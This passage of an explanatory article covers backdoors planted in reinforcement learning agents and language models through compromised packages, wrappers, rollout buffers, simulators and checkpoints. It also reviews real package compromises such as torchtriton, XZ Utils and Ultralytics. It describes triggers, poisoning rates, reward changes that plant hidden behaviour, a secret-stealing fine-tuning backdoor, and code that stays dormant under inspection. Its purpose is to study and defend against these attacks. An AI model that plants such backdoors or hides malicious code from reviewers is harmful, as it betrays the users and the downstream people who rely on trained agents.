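# Backdoors planted through reinforcement learning source code and packages

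## Reinforcement learning software, packages and backdoors

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers use RL to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Few write all their own software. Most install packages that others maintain, and some download agents that others have already trained.

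An attacker who alters a reinforcement learning (RL) package, or the file that holds a trained agent, can plant a backdoor. This is a hidden behaviour that the agent shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the agent does its job normally. The attacker never needs to see the agent. The published RL backdoors are research demonstrations. Attackers have compromised real software packages, but mostly to spread ordinary malware.

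### The training loop

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. Gymnasium is a standard programming interface for RL environments, and the first example in its *Basic Usage* guide is CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Each observation contains four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 500 steps.

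The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In modern RL it is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write the goal of training as the largest possible expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right], \quad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

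Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.98 if it is two steps away and 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away. Because the return includes future rewards, an attacker can make an action attractive either by raising its immediate reward or by changing what happens afterwards.

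### One sample's path through the code

Gymnasium is an open-source library that defines how environments and training programs exchange data. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Gymnasium* as the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which had become the de facto standard. Stable-Baselines3 is a popular open-source collection of training algorithms that works with Gymnasium. It includes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which most attacks in the recent literature target.

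Each frame of the Atari game Breakout starts in the simulator, where a call to `env.step(action)` advances the game and returns the next observation and the reward. The reward can also come from code outside the simulator. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that MuJoCo and PyBullet, two physics simulators common in robotics, only take in actions and return states, and that separate code computes the reward.

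The frame usually passes through wrappers before it reaches the agent. Wrappers are pieces of code around the environment that change observations, actions or rewards without changing the environment's own code. The documentation of DI-engine, another RL library, describes two typical ones in *env wrappers*. The first repeats an action over several frames, adds up the rewards and merges the last two frames into one. The second resizes the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. Users often have more wrappers than they asked for. Gymnasium puts three around most environments by default, so a user who adds one to its car-racing task ends up with four.

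From here the method `collect_rollouts` takes over, and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* shows the order of events. The policy network takes the current frame and returns an action, the logarithm of that action's probability, and an estimate of the return still to come (the value). The program passes the action to `env.step`, receives the reward and the next frame, and calls `rollout_buffer.add` to store the sample. The rollout buffer is the part that holds observations, actions and rewards until the learning algorithm uses them. For each step it records

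$$\big(s_t,\; a_t,\; \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),\; r_t,\; V(s_t)\big)$$

in the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): state, action, log-probability, reward and value. The same structure serves for language models, where the model's answer to a prompt is the sequence and each token is one step.

Once the buffer is full, `compute_returns_and_advantage` gives every stored action a score, the advantage. In its simplest form, which appears in the buffer code of GenRL, a further library, this is the return minus the value estimate. Suppose the policy gave "left" a probability of 0.25 and put the value at 0.60, and the next three rewards were 0, 0 and 1, after which the episode ended. The discounted return is 0.98, so the advantage is 0.38: moving left went better than the network had predicted. (Stable-Baselines3 by default blends such sums with later value estimates,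 which makes the scores less noisy.)

The loss function then turns the score into a change of weights. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the `train` method fetches a batch from the buffer and computes, for each sample,

$$L = -\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the present weights divided by its probability at the time of collection. If training has meanwhile raised "left" from 0.25 to 0.35, $\rho$ is 1.4, the clip cuts it to 1.2, and the sample's loss is −0.46. Beyond that limit the sample stops pushing the probability up. The method also rescales the advantages within each batch and adds a term for errors in the value estimate. Finally `loss.backward()` computes how the loss depends on each weight, and `optimizer.step()` changes the weights.

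With Stable-Baselines3's default settings, one environment supplies 2,048 samples, and `train` goes through them ten times in batches of 64. This produces 320 weight updates, with each sample used in ten of them. The library then discards the samples, according to its *Developer Guide*. AgileRL's *On-Policy Rollout Buffer* explains that this is done because old experience no longer fits the updated policy. Unless somebody kept a separate log, an investigator who later suspects that the agent has a backdoor can examine only the weights.

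Legitimate code also alters samples throughout this route. Wrappers resize observations and sum rewards. Stable-Baselines3 clips out-of-range actions before they reach the environment but stores the unclipped ones, and when a time limit cuts an episode short, it adds a discounted value estimate to the last reward. A reviewer who searches an RL library for lines that change rewards or observations will therefore find many legitimate ones.

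### How the code reaches a user

Wrappers, buffers and loss functions are reusable components that users take from a library and plug into their own training scripts. Vyas and colleagues argue that users seldom inspect or modify components such as buffers, because small edits can spoil training. The claim is plausible, but they support it by citing the paper that introduced Mamba, a neural network design for sequences, which offers little evidence about the habits of RL users. Components also depend on other packages. The Stable-Baselines3 file that collects rollouts imports NumPy, PyTorch and Gymnasium, so anyone who trains with it also runs code from at least three other projects.

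The same software exists in several forms.

| Form | Contents | What happens on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Source code and its history, on a site such as GitHub | The user can read the source and run a copy of it |
| Source distribution | An archive of the source files for one release | The installer builds the package, which may run the package's own build script |
| Wheel | A ready-built archive for one release | The installer unpacks the files without a build |
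| Compiled extension | Machine code, often from C or C++, usually inside a wheel | Python loads and runs it; the user cannot read it as source |
| Checkpoint | A policy's weights, often with settings or serialised Python objects | The library loads it to run the agent or continue training |

A package registry hosts source distributions and wheels. The main one for Python is PyPI, which `pip install` uses by default. Model hubs such as Hugging Face host checkpoints, typically as .pth or .zip files. According to recent release notes, Stable-Baselines3 now loads its zip files with PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which limits the code that a malicious checkpoint could run on loading.

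Any file that a user downloads in this way is an artefact, and it can differ from the public source. Somebody has to build a wheel, on a laptop or an automated build service, and upload it. PyPI checks that the uploader has permission to publish under the package's name, but it does not rebuild the wheel from the repository to check that they match. Some differences are harmless, since a build may leave out test files, write in a version number and compile C code, and different compilers rarely produce identical bytes. In packaging tampering, an attacker who gains permission to upload adds malicious code to the wheel, where people who read only the repository will not see it. In source tampering, the attacker puts the malicious code into the public source, so even an unaltered build contains it.

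Version numbers give little protection. According to Towers and colleagues, Gymnasium's convention is that any change to an environment's behaviour should come with a new version number, but a malicious publisher can ignore this. Checkpoints are even harder to verify. Because training involves random numbers, a second honest run will generally produce different weights, so nobody can verify a checkpoint by reading the training code.

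### Triggers, target actions and poisoning

The action that the attacker wants from the agent when the trigger appears is the target action. In one of Rathbun and colleagues' experiments the agent is a small wheeled robot at a crossroads and the target action is "accelerate", which makes it crash into another robot. Many papers describe the trigger as a patch on the observation:

$$s' = (1 - m)\,s + m\,\Delta$$

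Here $s$ is the clean observation, $\Delta$ holds the trigger's values, and the mask $m$ contains a 1 wherever the trigger replaces the original and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication works pixel by pixel. Take a picture of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

- clean observation: $s = (0.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$
- mask: $m = (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$
- trigger values: $\Delta = (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$
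- triggered observation: $s' = (0.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.4,\ 1)$

The trigger leaves the first three pixels unchanged and turns the last one white. Vyas and colleagues similarly use a white patch in the corner of the screen. Rathbun and colleagues' Atari trigger is a six-by-six-pixel checkerboard, which covers about half a percent of an 84-by-84 frame.

Rathbun and colleagues also require that no triggered observation occur in normal play. If the game sometimes draws a white pixel in the last position anyway, the agent cannot tell whether the attacker put it there. The backdoor would then activate by accident, or training would remove it. They define a trigger more broadly than the patch formula does, as any function that turns a clean state into a marked one. For simulated robots, whose observations are lists of numbers, they append a number as a flag.

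An attacker who works during training has to show the agent the trigger often enough for it to learn the response. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples or time steps that the attack alters, and a lower rate is harder to notice. Rathbun and colleagues place the trigger in 0.3% of time steps on Atari games and 1% on simulated robots. In a buffer of 2,048 samples, that is about six samples for Atari and about twenty for the robots. These rates count only the steps that show the trigger. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attack also interferes with a further 0.3% of steps afterwards, so the full share is closer to 1.3%. An attacker who edits the weights of a finished checkpoint poisons no samples.

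### Measuring an attack

A successful backdoor has to work when the trigger is present and go unnoticed when it is absent, and researchers measure these two properties separately.

The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when it receives the trigger. Vyas and colleagues measure it as the share of target actions in episodes with the trigger. For games, Rathbun and colleagues average the probability that the policy gives to the target action over many triggered states. With continuous actions, such as the force in a robot's joints, no agent hits a target exactly, so Rathbun and colleagues count any action whose components are all within 0.2 of the target's. For a target of (−1, −1), the action (−0.9, −0.85) counts as a success, but (−0.9, −0.7) does not, because its second component is 0.3 away. The rate also needs a baseline, because an agent that presses buttons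 at random in a game with four actions has a success rate of 25% without a backdoor.

Clean performance is the agent's return when no trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues report it as benign return, in the task's own points. Vyas and colleagues report clean data accuracy, a term from work on image classifiers that they use for the backdoored agent's performance relative to a clean agent's. Dividing the poisoned agents' score by the clean agents' score often converts benign return to clean data accuracy. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, Rathbun and colleagues' poisoned agents averaged 1,627.8 and their unpoisoned ones 1,736.3, which gives a clean data accuracy of about 94%. The division is misleading when scores are negative. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, it also gives 94%, even though the poisoned agents did slightly better, scoring −5.1 to the clean agents' −5.4.

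Vyas and colleagues also use the attack effectiveness rate, the average percentage drop in return when the trigger appears. An agent that scores 400 without the trigger and 100 with it has a rate of 75%. This rate can differ from the success rate, which measures how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger appears. They tested TrojDRL, an older attack often used as a baseline, on the game Q\*bert. The agent took the target action only 33% of the time but still lost 75% of its return.

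Rathbun and colleagues also ran TrojDRL on Q\*bert and measured a success rate of 88%. The gap is wider on Breakout, where they measured 98.5% and Vyas and colleagues measured 27%. Differences in set-up and in how the papers define success rate may explain this, but success rates from different papers clearly cannot be compared directly.

### Backdoors and ordinary malware

In computer security, "backdoor" often means a hidden way into a machine, but the RL literature uses the word for behaviour inside a trained policy. This differs from malware, which acts on the computer that runs the package by copying passwords, opening a connection for the attacker or encrypting files, and can do so whatever the package is for. A policy backdoor does its damage through the agent's decisions, wherever the agent works.

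Planting a backdoor through a training package requires running malicious code on the victim's machine, even if that code only does arithmetic on rewards. Some research attacks assume greater access. Rathbun and colleagues note that attacks such as SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which rewrite the agent's stored training data, often require malware with direct access to the training machine's memory.

After a malware infection, the victim can wipe the machine and change the passwords, but wiping the machine does not remove a backdoor that an agent has already learned. The backdoor is stored in the agent's weights and is present in every copy of the checkpoint. A malware scanner on the robot that runs the agent has little to detect, because the backdoored policy can perform the same multiplications as a clean one, with different numbers.

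## What an attacker who controls the package can do

The attacker is anyone who can change what users install. That may be the maintainer of an RL library, someone who has stolen the maintainer's password, a contributor whose change passed review, or a stranger who uploads a package with a similar name. Rathbun and colleagues point out that companies that rent out computers for training also qualify, because they could alter the training software that runs on their machines.

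The attacker wants an agent that takes the target action when the trigger appears and otherwise scores well enough for the user to deploy it. The attacker must put the malicious code in the package before training starts, often months before the agent is finished, and can correct a mistake only if the user installs an update.

Somebody must still show the trigger to the deployed agent, and controlling the package does not give the attacker a way to do that. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) lists the access that each attack needs during training and after deployment. TrojDRL, for instance, has to change what the agent observes at both stages. For a robot in a public street, a sticker in front of the camera might be enough. An outsider has far fewer ways to show a trigger to an agent that reads only a factory's internal sensors.

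According to Vyas and colleagues, users typically choose a network design that does well on benchmarks, copy a reference implementation and connect its parts with their own script. If they start from a checkpoint, they keep its original settings so that it still works. They then judge the agent by its score in their own environment, a test that an agent with a well-made backdoor passes. The user therefore trusts the publisher, the site that hosts the file, and everyone who wrote a package that the file imports.

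### The stages of the supply chain

Vyas and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, divide the making of an agent into five stages:

- **Source:** the user obtains code or a pretrained checkpoint from a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face.
- **Components:** the user adds libraries, wrappers and configuration files.
- **Build:** the training run produces or adjusts the weights.
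- **Packaging:** somebody saves the weights and their metadata as a versioned file.
- **Deployment:** the user validates the agent and puts it to work.

An attacker without access to the training run may still have three points of attack: the choice of a pretrained model, the choice of components, and the packaging of the finished model.

The word "build" can mislead a software engineer, for whom it means turning source code into a package, with no training involved. An RL agent depends on two supply chains. In the first, developers write a library, build it and upload it. In the second, a user installs that library, trains an agent, saves it and deploys it.

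Vyas and colleagues base their stages on version 0.1 of a threat list from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from authors to users. That version is out of date. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025, with a new set of requirements, the Source Track, for how projects write, review and store code. The older list, SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, ran from A to H, and SLSA now uses A to I. The two correspond roughly as follows, with examples for an RL library:

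| Threat in version 1.2 | Letter in version 0.1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | Out of scope | The maintainer writes a backdoor into their own rollout buffer |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | A | A contributor gets a harmful change to the loss function accepted |
| C. Source code management | B | An intruder alters the repository through the server that hosts it |
| D. External build parameters | C | Someone builds the wheel from an unofficial copy of the code |
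| E. Build process | D | A compromised build server inserts code into every wheel |
| F. Artefact publication | F | A thief with an upload password publishes a wheel of their own |
| G. Distribution channel | G | A mirror site serves an altered wheel |
| H. Package selection | H | The user installs a package with a nearly identical name |
| I. Usage | Not listed | The user runs a sound package with unsafe settings |
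| Dependencies (no letter) | E | A library that the package relies on contains the harmful code |

SLSA now assigns a letter to the threat of a malicious producer, but its controls still cannot directly stop maintainers who sabotage their own project. SLSA calls F, the upload threat, the most direct because it is the easiest to carry out. An attacker with permission to upload does not need to get a change past a reviewer or break into a build server.

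SLSA's treatment of dependencies fits RL less neatly. It covers only build-time dependencies and treats a library loaded at runtime as a separate artefact with its own threats. An RL library is usually a runtime dependency, since the training script loads it when it runs. But if training counts as building a checkpoint, the library fits SLSA's definition of a build dependency, which is anything present in the build environment that can influence the output. The simulator, the wrappers, NumPy and PyTorch would then all be build dependencies of the agent's weights. SLSA is still developing its Dependency Track and for now advises users to apply its checks to each dependency in turn.

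### The point of infection

Vyas and colleagues define the point of infection as the earliest compromised stage in the chain. Suppose a user adds a malicious buffer to a project in March and trains an agent in April. The point of infection is the component stage in March, even though the weights don't acquire the backdoor until April.

The repair depends on whether the attacker altered the buffer or the saved policy. If the buffer is compromised, discarding the weights and training again with it produces another backdoored agent, even if the user changes the network's design, because the buffer corrupts any network trained with it. If the March buffer was clean and somebody altered the saved policy in May, the infection happened during packaging, and retraining with the original code produces a clean agent.

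Using the definition, an investigator can trace the backdoor only as far back as the user's own project. The buffer's own history might go back to a password stolen in January, and every other project that installed the same release shares that origin. Anyone who wants to warn the other victims therefore has to trace the library's supply chain as well as the agent's.

### What tampering leaves behind

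Source tampering normally leaves a commit, the repository's record of a change. It shows the altered lines, a date and an account name, and often links to a discussion between the author and a reviewer. Anyone can find it years later if the history is intact. SLSA describes two ways to tamper with that history. An attacker can publish a release from a malicious commit and then overwrite the branch to remove the commit. They can also move a release tag, the label that marks a version, to different code. Level 2 and above of SLSA's Source Track require the hosting system to prevent both.

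A reader can also see the malicious lines and not recognize them as harmful. SLSA calls a harmful change that looks harmless a "bugdoor", and states that it does not currently address this threat or that of reviewers who approve changes without reading them. Reviewers cannot check some files by reading them at all. SLSA's example is a JPEG image, whose changes appear only as altered bytes. A repository for an RL library could contain a compiled simulator or a saved policy, which are no easier to read.

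Checks on the build will not catch tampering with the source code. The build server's signed statement that it used the official code is true, because the official code was tampered with, and a reproducible build produces the same malicious wheel every time.

Tampering during packaging leaves no trace in the repository, but the released file no longer matches the source code there. For a pure Python library, a user can unpack the wheel and compare its files with the tagged source, which will reveal any extra module or changed line. A compiled extension is harder to check because the user needs a reproducible build to compare machine code. Provenance can help in both cases, since a tampered file's provenance may be missing, or may name an unofficial copy of the repository or an unexpected build service. If the attacker alters a finished wheel and attaches the original provenance, the file's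 hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, will not match the recorded one. A compromised build server is more dangerous because it may be able to sign false provenance for a malicious file.

Nobody can rebuild a checkpoint exactly, but a hash from the original publisher lets users detect later changes to the file. It does not protect a user who downloads the wrong policy in the first place. Vyas and colleagues describe attackers who upload altered policies under deceptively similar names, and such an attacker can publish a correct hash of the malicious file.

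### What the code can alter

Where an attacker hides code does not limit what that code can change, because Python does not isolate libraries from one another. Any code that the training process imports runs with the same permissions as the user's own script, so code hidden in a rollout buffer can replace a function in the environment or overwrite the network's weights.

| What the code alters | How this could plant or hide a backdoor |
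|---|---|
| Observations | Put the trigger into some frames so that the agent learns to recognise it |
| Actions | Carry out or record the target action in place of the agent's choice |
| Rewards | Pay extra when the target action follows the trigger |
| Loss | Add a term that favours the target action |
| Random numbers | Make the agent try the target action more often when the trigger is present |
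| Weights | Change a few values just before the program saves the policy |
| Evaluation results | Hide a drop in performance or give a backdoor test false answers |

Vyas and colleagues compare RL attacks that change observations, actions, rewards or finished weights. An attacker who controls the package could also tamper with random numbers and evaluation results because of where the code runs in the process, but Vyas and colleagues do not list this among the published attacks.

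A small change to the reward can be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose that in some situation moving right earns a return of 10 and moving left earns 9. If the malicious code adds 2 to the reward for moving left whenever the trigger is present, moving left then earns 11, and the agent learns to prefer it. Without the trigger, moving right is still better. If the trigger appears in 1% of steps, the average reward in the user's log rises by at most 0.02 per step, which is easy to overlook in a noisy training curve.

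Falsifying evaluation results is of limited use to an attacker, because a backdoored agent should score well without the trigger anyway, and a user who tests it with separate software will see the true score. Falsification is more dangerous when a backdoor test runs inside the compromised process, where the malicious code can give the test the outputs of a clean policy.

### What the attacker does not know

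The author of a general-purpose library does not know what task a user will train on, which data they will use or how they will set the options. A white pixel is useless as a trigger if the observations are joint angles. The target action may also mean different things in different environments. Action 0 pushes the cart left in CartPole and does nothing in Breakout.

When it runs, the package's code can read the size of the observations and the number of actions from the environment, and stay inactive unless they match a task the attacker has prepared for. Each check adds lines that a reviewer might question. Users who keep the default settings make the attacker's guesses easier, because the attacker can test the attack with the same settings beforehand.

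*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate attack, on language models, in which the attacker also doesn't know the victim's training setup. The attacker hides malicious code among the files that define a downloaded model. The victim then continues training the model on private data, using a training script and framework that the attacker has never seen. The attack targets supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, rather than RL.

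The attacker wants passwords and similar secrets from the data but does not know what they are, so the code searches for the text that typically surrounds them. To find a software access key, it looks for a label such as "key" with an equals sign within four tokens on either side. It gives each secret a predictable identifier and trains the model to return the secret when queried with that identifier. The attacker can later query the model with each identifier, and a check code in each answer shows whether the secret is real or made up. In the default set-up, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, counting only exact recoveries.

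How much the attacker has to guess depends on the package. The developer of a simulator for one type of robot knows roughly what the agent will see and do. Someone who tampers with a finished policy can experiment on the neural network directly. The author of a widely used buffer knows the least but reaches the most varied users. None of them can tell whether the backdoor worked in a particular victim's agent unless the code reports back to them, and that network traffic could reveal the attack.

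### How much privilege the attacks need

Vyas and colleagues say that their two attacks need far less privilege than earlier ones, which they describe as requiring full access to the training code. This claim is misleading for TrojanentRL, their malicious rollout buffer. In their own comparison, TrojanentRL modifies states, actions and rewards. Q-Incept modifies the same three, and they class Q-Incept as an attack that needs training-time access. Once the buffer is running inside the trainer's process, it can do whatever a training-time attacker can. An attacker could also put the older TrojDRL into a package and deliver it the same way.

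With TrojanentRL, the attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's server or find the training script, because the victim installs the malicious code and gives it permission to run. But the attacker does have to get that code into a package the victim will choose. This might take one stolen password for a small wrapper with a single maintainer, and considerably more for a library where two people must review each change and releases are built on a protected server.

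The claim holds up better for InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a trained policy. The attacker needs no training data or access to the training run. If the policy file contains only numbers, it cannot read the user's disk or interfere with other programs, as a malicious library could. The attacker still needs complete control of the file the user downloads.

Liu and colleagues list read and write access separately for the victim's observations, rewards and policy. Their own attack, SCAB, uses a downloaded opponent that trains against the victim's agent and influences it only through legal moves in the game. By their count, SCAB needs neither kind of access to any of the three.

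That count depends on the form in which the user gets the opponent. The opponent has to keep a running total of its rewards and switch between several behaviours, which Liu and colleagues concede is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. If the user downloads it as a Python program and runs it inside the training process, its author could include any of the changes in the table above. To limit the opponent to the access that Liu and colleagues describe, the user would have to run it in an isolated program that receives observations and returns moves.

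### Whether a backdoor is worth the trouble

Liu and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to the older attacks, arguing that read and write access to the victim's training "would obviate the need to attack". Somebody who can rewrite rewards on a company's server can probably copy its data or ruin the training run, and has little reason to plant a backdoor in an agent.

Attackers who control the package have little reason to plant a backdoor if their target is on the machine that runs it. They can steal passwords immediately, for example, and the known compromises of real packages have mostly served such purposes. The same is true if the compromised library still runs the agent after deployment, because it could then replace the agent's actions directly. A backdoor is less reliable because the agent may not learn it, the user may never deploy that agent, and the attacker still has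 to present the trigger to the agent.

Agents are often deployed on a different machine from the one used to train them. A robotics company can train a policy on a server, export the weights and load them on a robot that runs different software. Malware on the server may be unable to reach the robot, but a backdoor in the weights is copied with them. In laboratory tests, Rathbun and colleagues used their malicious simulator, Daze, to train an agent whose backdoor also worked on real robot hardware. A backdoor can also remain in agents already trained with a malicious release after the maintainers withdraw it.

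Li and colleagues' attack gets past an even stronger barrier, a training machine with no outside connection. Ordinary malware on such a machine could steal a secret but not send it anywhere. The malicious code instead stores the secrets in the model's weights. When the victim offers the finished model as an online service, the attacker retrieves them by querying it. The attack steals data rather than planting a harmful action in an RL agent, and the attacker controls only the model's own computation, not the rest of the training process. Still, it shows why access during training may not be enough for an attacker, who here can get the secrets out only through the finished model.

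### Who is downstream

Students and researchers who train agents to play games probably have the least at stake, since a backdoor would mainly spoil their results. The consequences are more serious where agents control machines or money. Rathbun and colleagues list robot hands, humanoid robots and autonomous navigation among the uses of RL simulators, and Liu and colleagues add self-driving cars and automated trading. A backdoor can also affect people who never install an RL package. For example, a warehouse that buys a robot receives a finished policy and may not know which libraries produced it.

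Others download trained models and build on them. Liu and colleagues put downloads of pretrained models from Hugging Face at over 2.6 billion, but this figure includes all kinds of models, so it is a poor measure of how many people use RL policies.

By 2026 the downstream users also include developers of language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, solve problems or use software tools. Many use RL for this stage, called post-training, with open-source libraries such as TRL and verl. Malicious code in such a library could interfere at the same points as in a library for training game-playing agents or robots. The trigger may be much easier to deliver, however, because it can be a phrase that an attacker types into a chat or places on a web page the model will read. The target action could be a harmful command to one of the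 model's tools.

Developers also share training tasks for language models through sites such as Prime Intellect's Environments Hub. A shared environment can include the code that scores the answers as well as the tasks. Its author then controls both observations and rewards, which is more control than the developer of a physics simulator such as MuJoCo usually has.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways to plant a backdoor through the supply chain of language-model agents. An attacker can put poisoned examples into fine-tuning data, publish a base model whose backdoor may survive later training on clean data, or poison an environment where a developer records an agent's behaviour as training material. In the third case, the attacker needs no access to the developer's data because the developer collects the poisoned examples. The paper studies fine-tuning on such recordings, so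 it does not show how well poisoning an environment would work on a model that learns from rewards.

Users who think they are downloading only weights may also be downloading code. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require the user to run code supplied with the model. They also cite a larger survey that counted over 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine.

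Good security at one company does not make up for a compromised supplier. SLSA rates each artefact separately from its dependencies, so a robot manufacturer could meet the highest Build Track level for its own software and still ship a policy that it trained with a malicious wrapper.

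## Real compromises of software packages, 2022 to 2026

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, many with names that imitate popular ones. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Attacks on packages that many people already use are more dangerous. The attacker gets malicious code into an official release, or into a file that the installer fetches instead, and users receive it when they routinely install or update the package.

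Attackers compromised the six packages below. None is an RL library, and XZ Utils and telnyx are unrelated to machine learning. But the first attack reached users of PyTorch, which the RL library Stable-Baselines3 requires.

| Package | Date | Way in | Payload | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | December 2022 | A name that PyTorch had not registered on PyPI | Theft of files and keys | Up to five days |
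| XZ Utils | February and March 2024 | Someone with the project's own publishing rights | Hidden access to servers | About a month |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | The build workflow, then an old upload token | Cryptocurrency miner | Over 12 hours |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Credentials exposed by a security scanner | Theft of credentials | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | March 2026 | Credentials exposed by the same scanner | Theft of credentials | 3 h 42 min |
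| PyTorch Lightning | April 2026 | Not established | Theft of credentials | At least 18 min |

### A name that PyTorch had not registered

PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds and hosts them on its own package index. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on torchtriton, a package for compiling GPU programs, which PyTorch kept on the same index. PyTorch had not registered that name on PyPI, so somebody else was able to register it and upload a malicious package. When a user installed a nightly build, pip found both packages and chose the one on PyPI because, according to PyTorch, the PyPI index takes precedence. This kind of attack, called dependency confusion, did not require a password or access to PyTorch's repository or build servers.

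Comparing PyTorch's own torchtriton wheel with its source would not have revealed the attack, since neither had changed. The package on PyPI contained an extra compiled program that collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, which often hold passwords for online services. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the user's SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent all this out inside encrypted DNS queries, the requests a computer normally makes to look up internet addresses.

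The program uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes. A file of that size holds fewer than 25,000 weights at four bytes each, so the limit excluded most saved neural networks but hardly any keys or password files.

The malicious package reached people who installed a Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December. Users of the stable releases were safe. According to PyTorch's notice, the package's "malicious binary" ran only when a program imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people installed the package without losing any data. PyTorch does not estimate how many people installed it or how many lost data.

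PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December and does not say who reported it. It withdrew the affected nightly builds, switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. According to Wiz (2022), a security company, the creator of the malicious package later claimed to have had no bad intentions and to have deleted the data, but the victims had no way to check these claims.

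### Release archives that differed from the repository

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024 the software developer Andres Freund announced that somebody had put a backdoor into it, here meaning a hidden way into a machine. The vulnerability, CVE-2024-3094, affected version 5.6.0, released in late February, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

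The attacker had split the code into two parts. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that most of it was in the public repository, hidden in compressed test files. Patrakov (2024), in a reply to Freund, names two of them, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` and `good-large_compressed.lzma`. A compression library needs damaged and unusual test files, so unreadable data among them would not surprise a reviewer. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the files.

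The second part was a line in a build script that activated the hidden code. It appeared only in the release archives, which the project published for others to build from, and not in the copies that GitHub generates directly from the repository. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra line, but release archives of C programs routinely contain generated build scripts that the repository lacks, so such a difference was not suspicious in itself. The attack therefore combined source tampering with packaging tampering, and building from the repository alone would have left the code in the test files inactive.

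During a build from the release archive, the malicious code worked in three steps:

1. The extra line ran a hidden script while the build system was examining the user's machine.
2. The script checked that the machine was running Linux on an x86-64 processor, that it used the usual GNU compiler and linker, and that the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two common formats for Linux software.
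3. If all these conditions held, the script changed the build instructions so that the finished library, liblzma, contained additional machine code.

Freund suspects that the attacker added the packaging condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A developer who compiled XZ by hand to examine it would have got a clean library.

The malicious code targeted the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH, the usual version, does not use liblzma on its own, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which manages background programs on Linux. Systemd's library loads liblzma, and the malicious code used this connection to replace a function that the server calls when it checks a login key. Freund had not yet worked out what the replacement accepted, but he thought it probably let an attacker log in without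 valid credentials or run commands on the machine.

Freund found the backdoor because logins on his Debian system had become slow. A failed login took 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 seconds with the malicious one. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults, and at first he suspected Debian's packaging. When he found the backdoor, the malicious releases had been public for about a month, but distributions had mostly adopted them only in pre-release versions.

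Version 5.6.1 included changes meant to suppress the valgrind errors, and the person who made those changes openly discussed them on mailing lists as fixes. Freund therefore thought it more likely that this person was directly involved than that an intruder had taken over their computer. If he was right, the attacker was a member of the project and did not need to steal a password.

The malicious code in XZ also stayed inactive outside the conditions its author had planned for. Even after a successful build, it did nothing if the user started the server from an ordinary terminal, and it appeared to detect some debugging tools. A malicious RL package could use similar checks to stay inactive on a reviewer's laptop and activate in a long training run on a server.

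### A build that added the malware

Ultralytics develops YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and distributes it as a Python package. The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on GitHub's servers. It published them through PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives an approved workflow a short-lived credential for each upload. In December 2024, attackers still published four malicious versions (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46) in two rounds.

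In the first round, the attackers targeted the cache, a store of files that the workflow reuses to save time. The build took malicious code from the cache, and the legitimate workflow uploaded the result to PyPI with a valid attestation, a signed record of where the release came from. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestation helped investigators by showing that the workflow had published the release, so the malicious code had to be in either the repository or the build. They later traced it to the cache. Users installing the package got no warning from the attestation, because everything it recorded was true.

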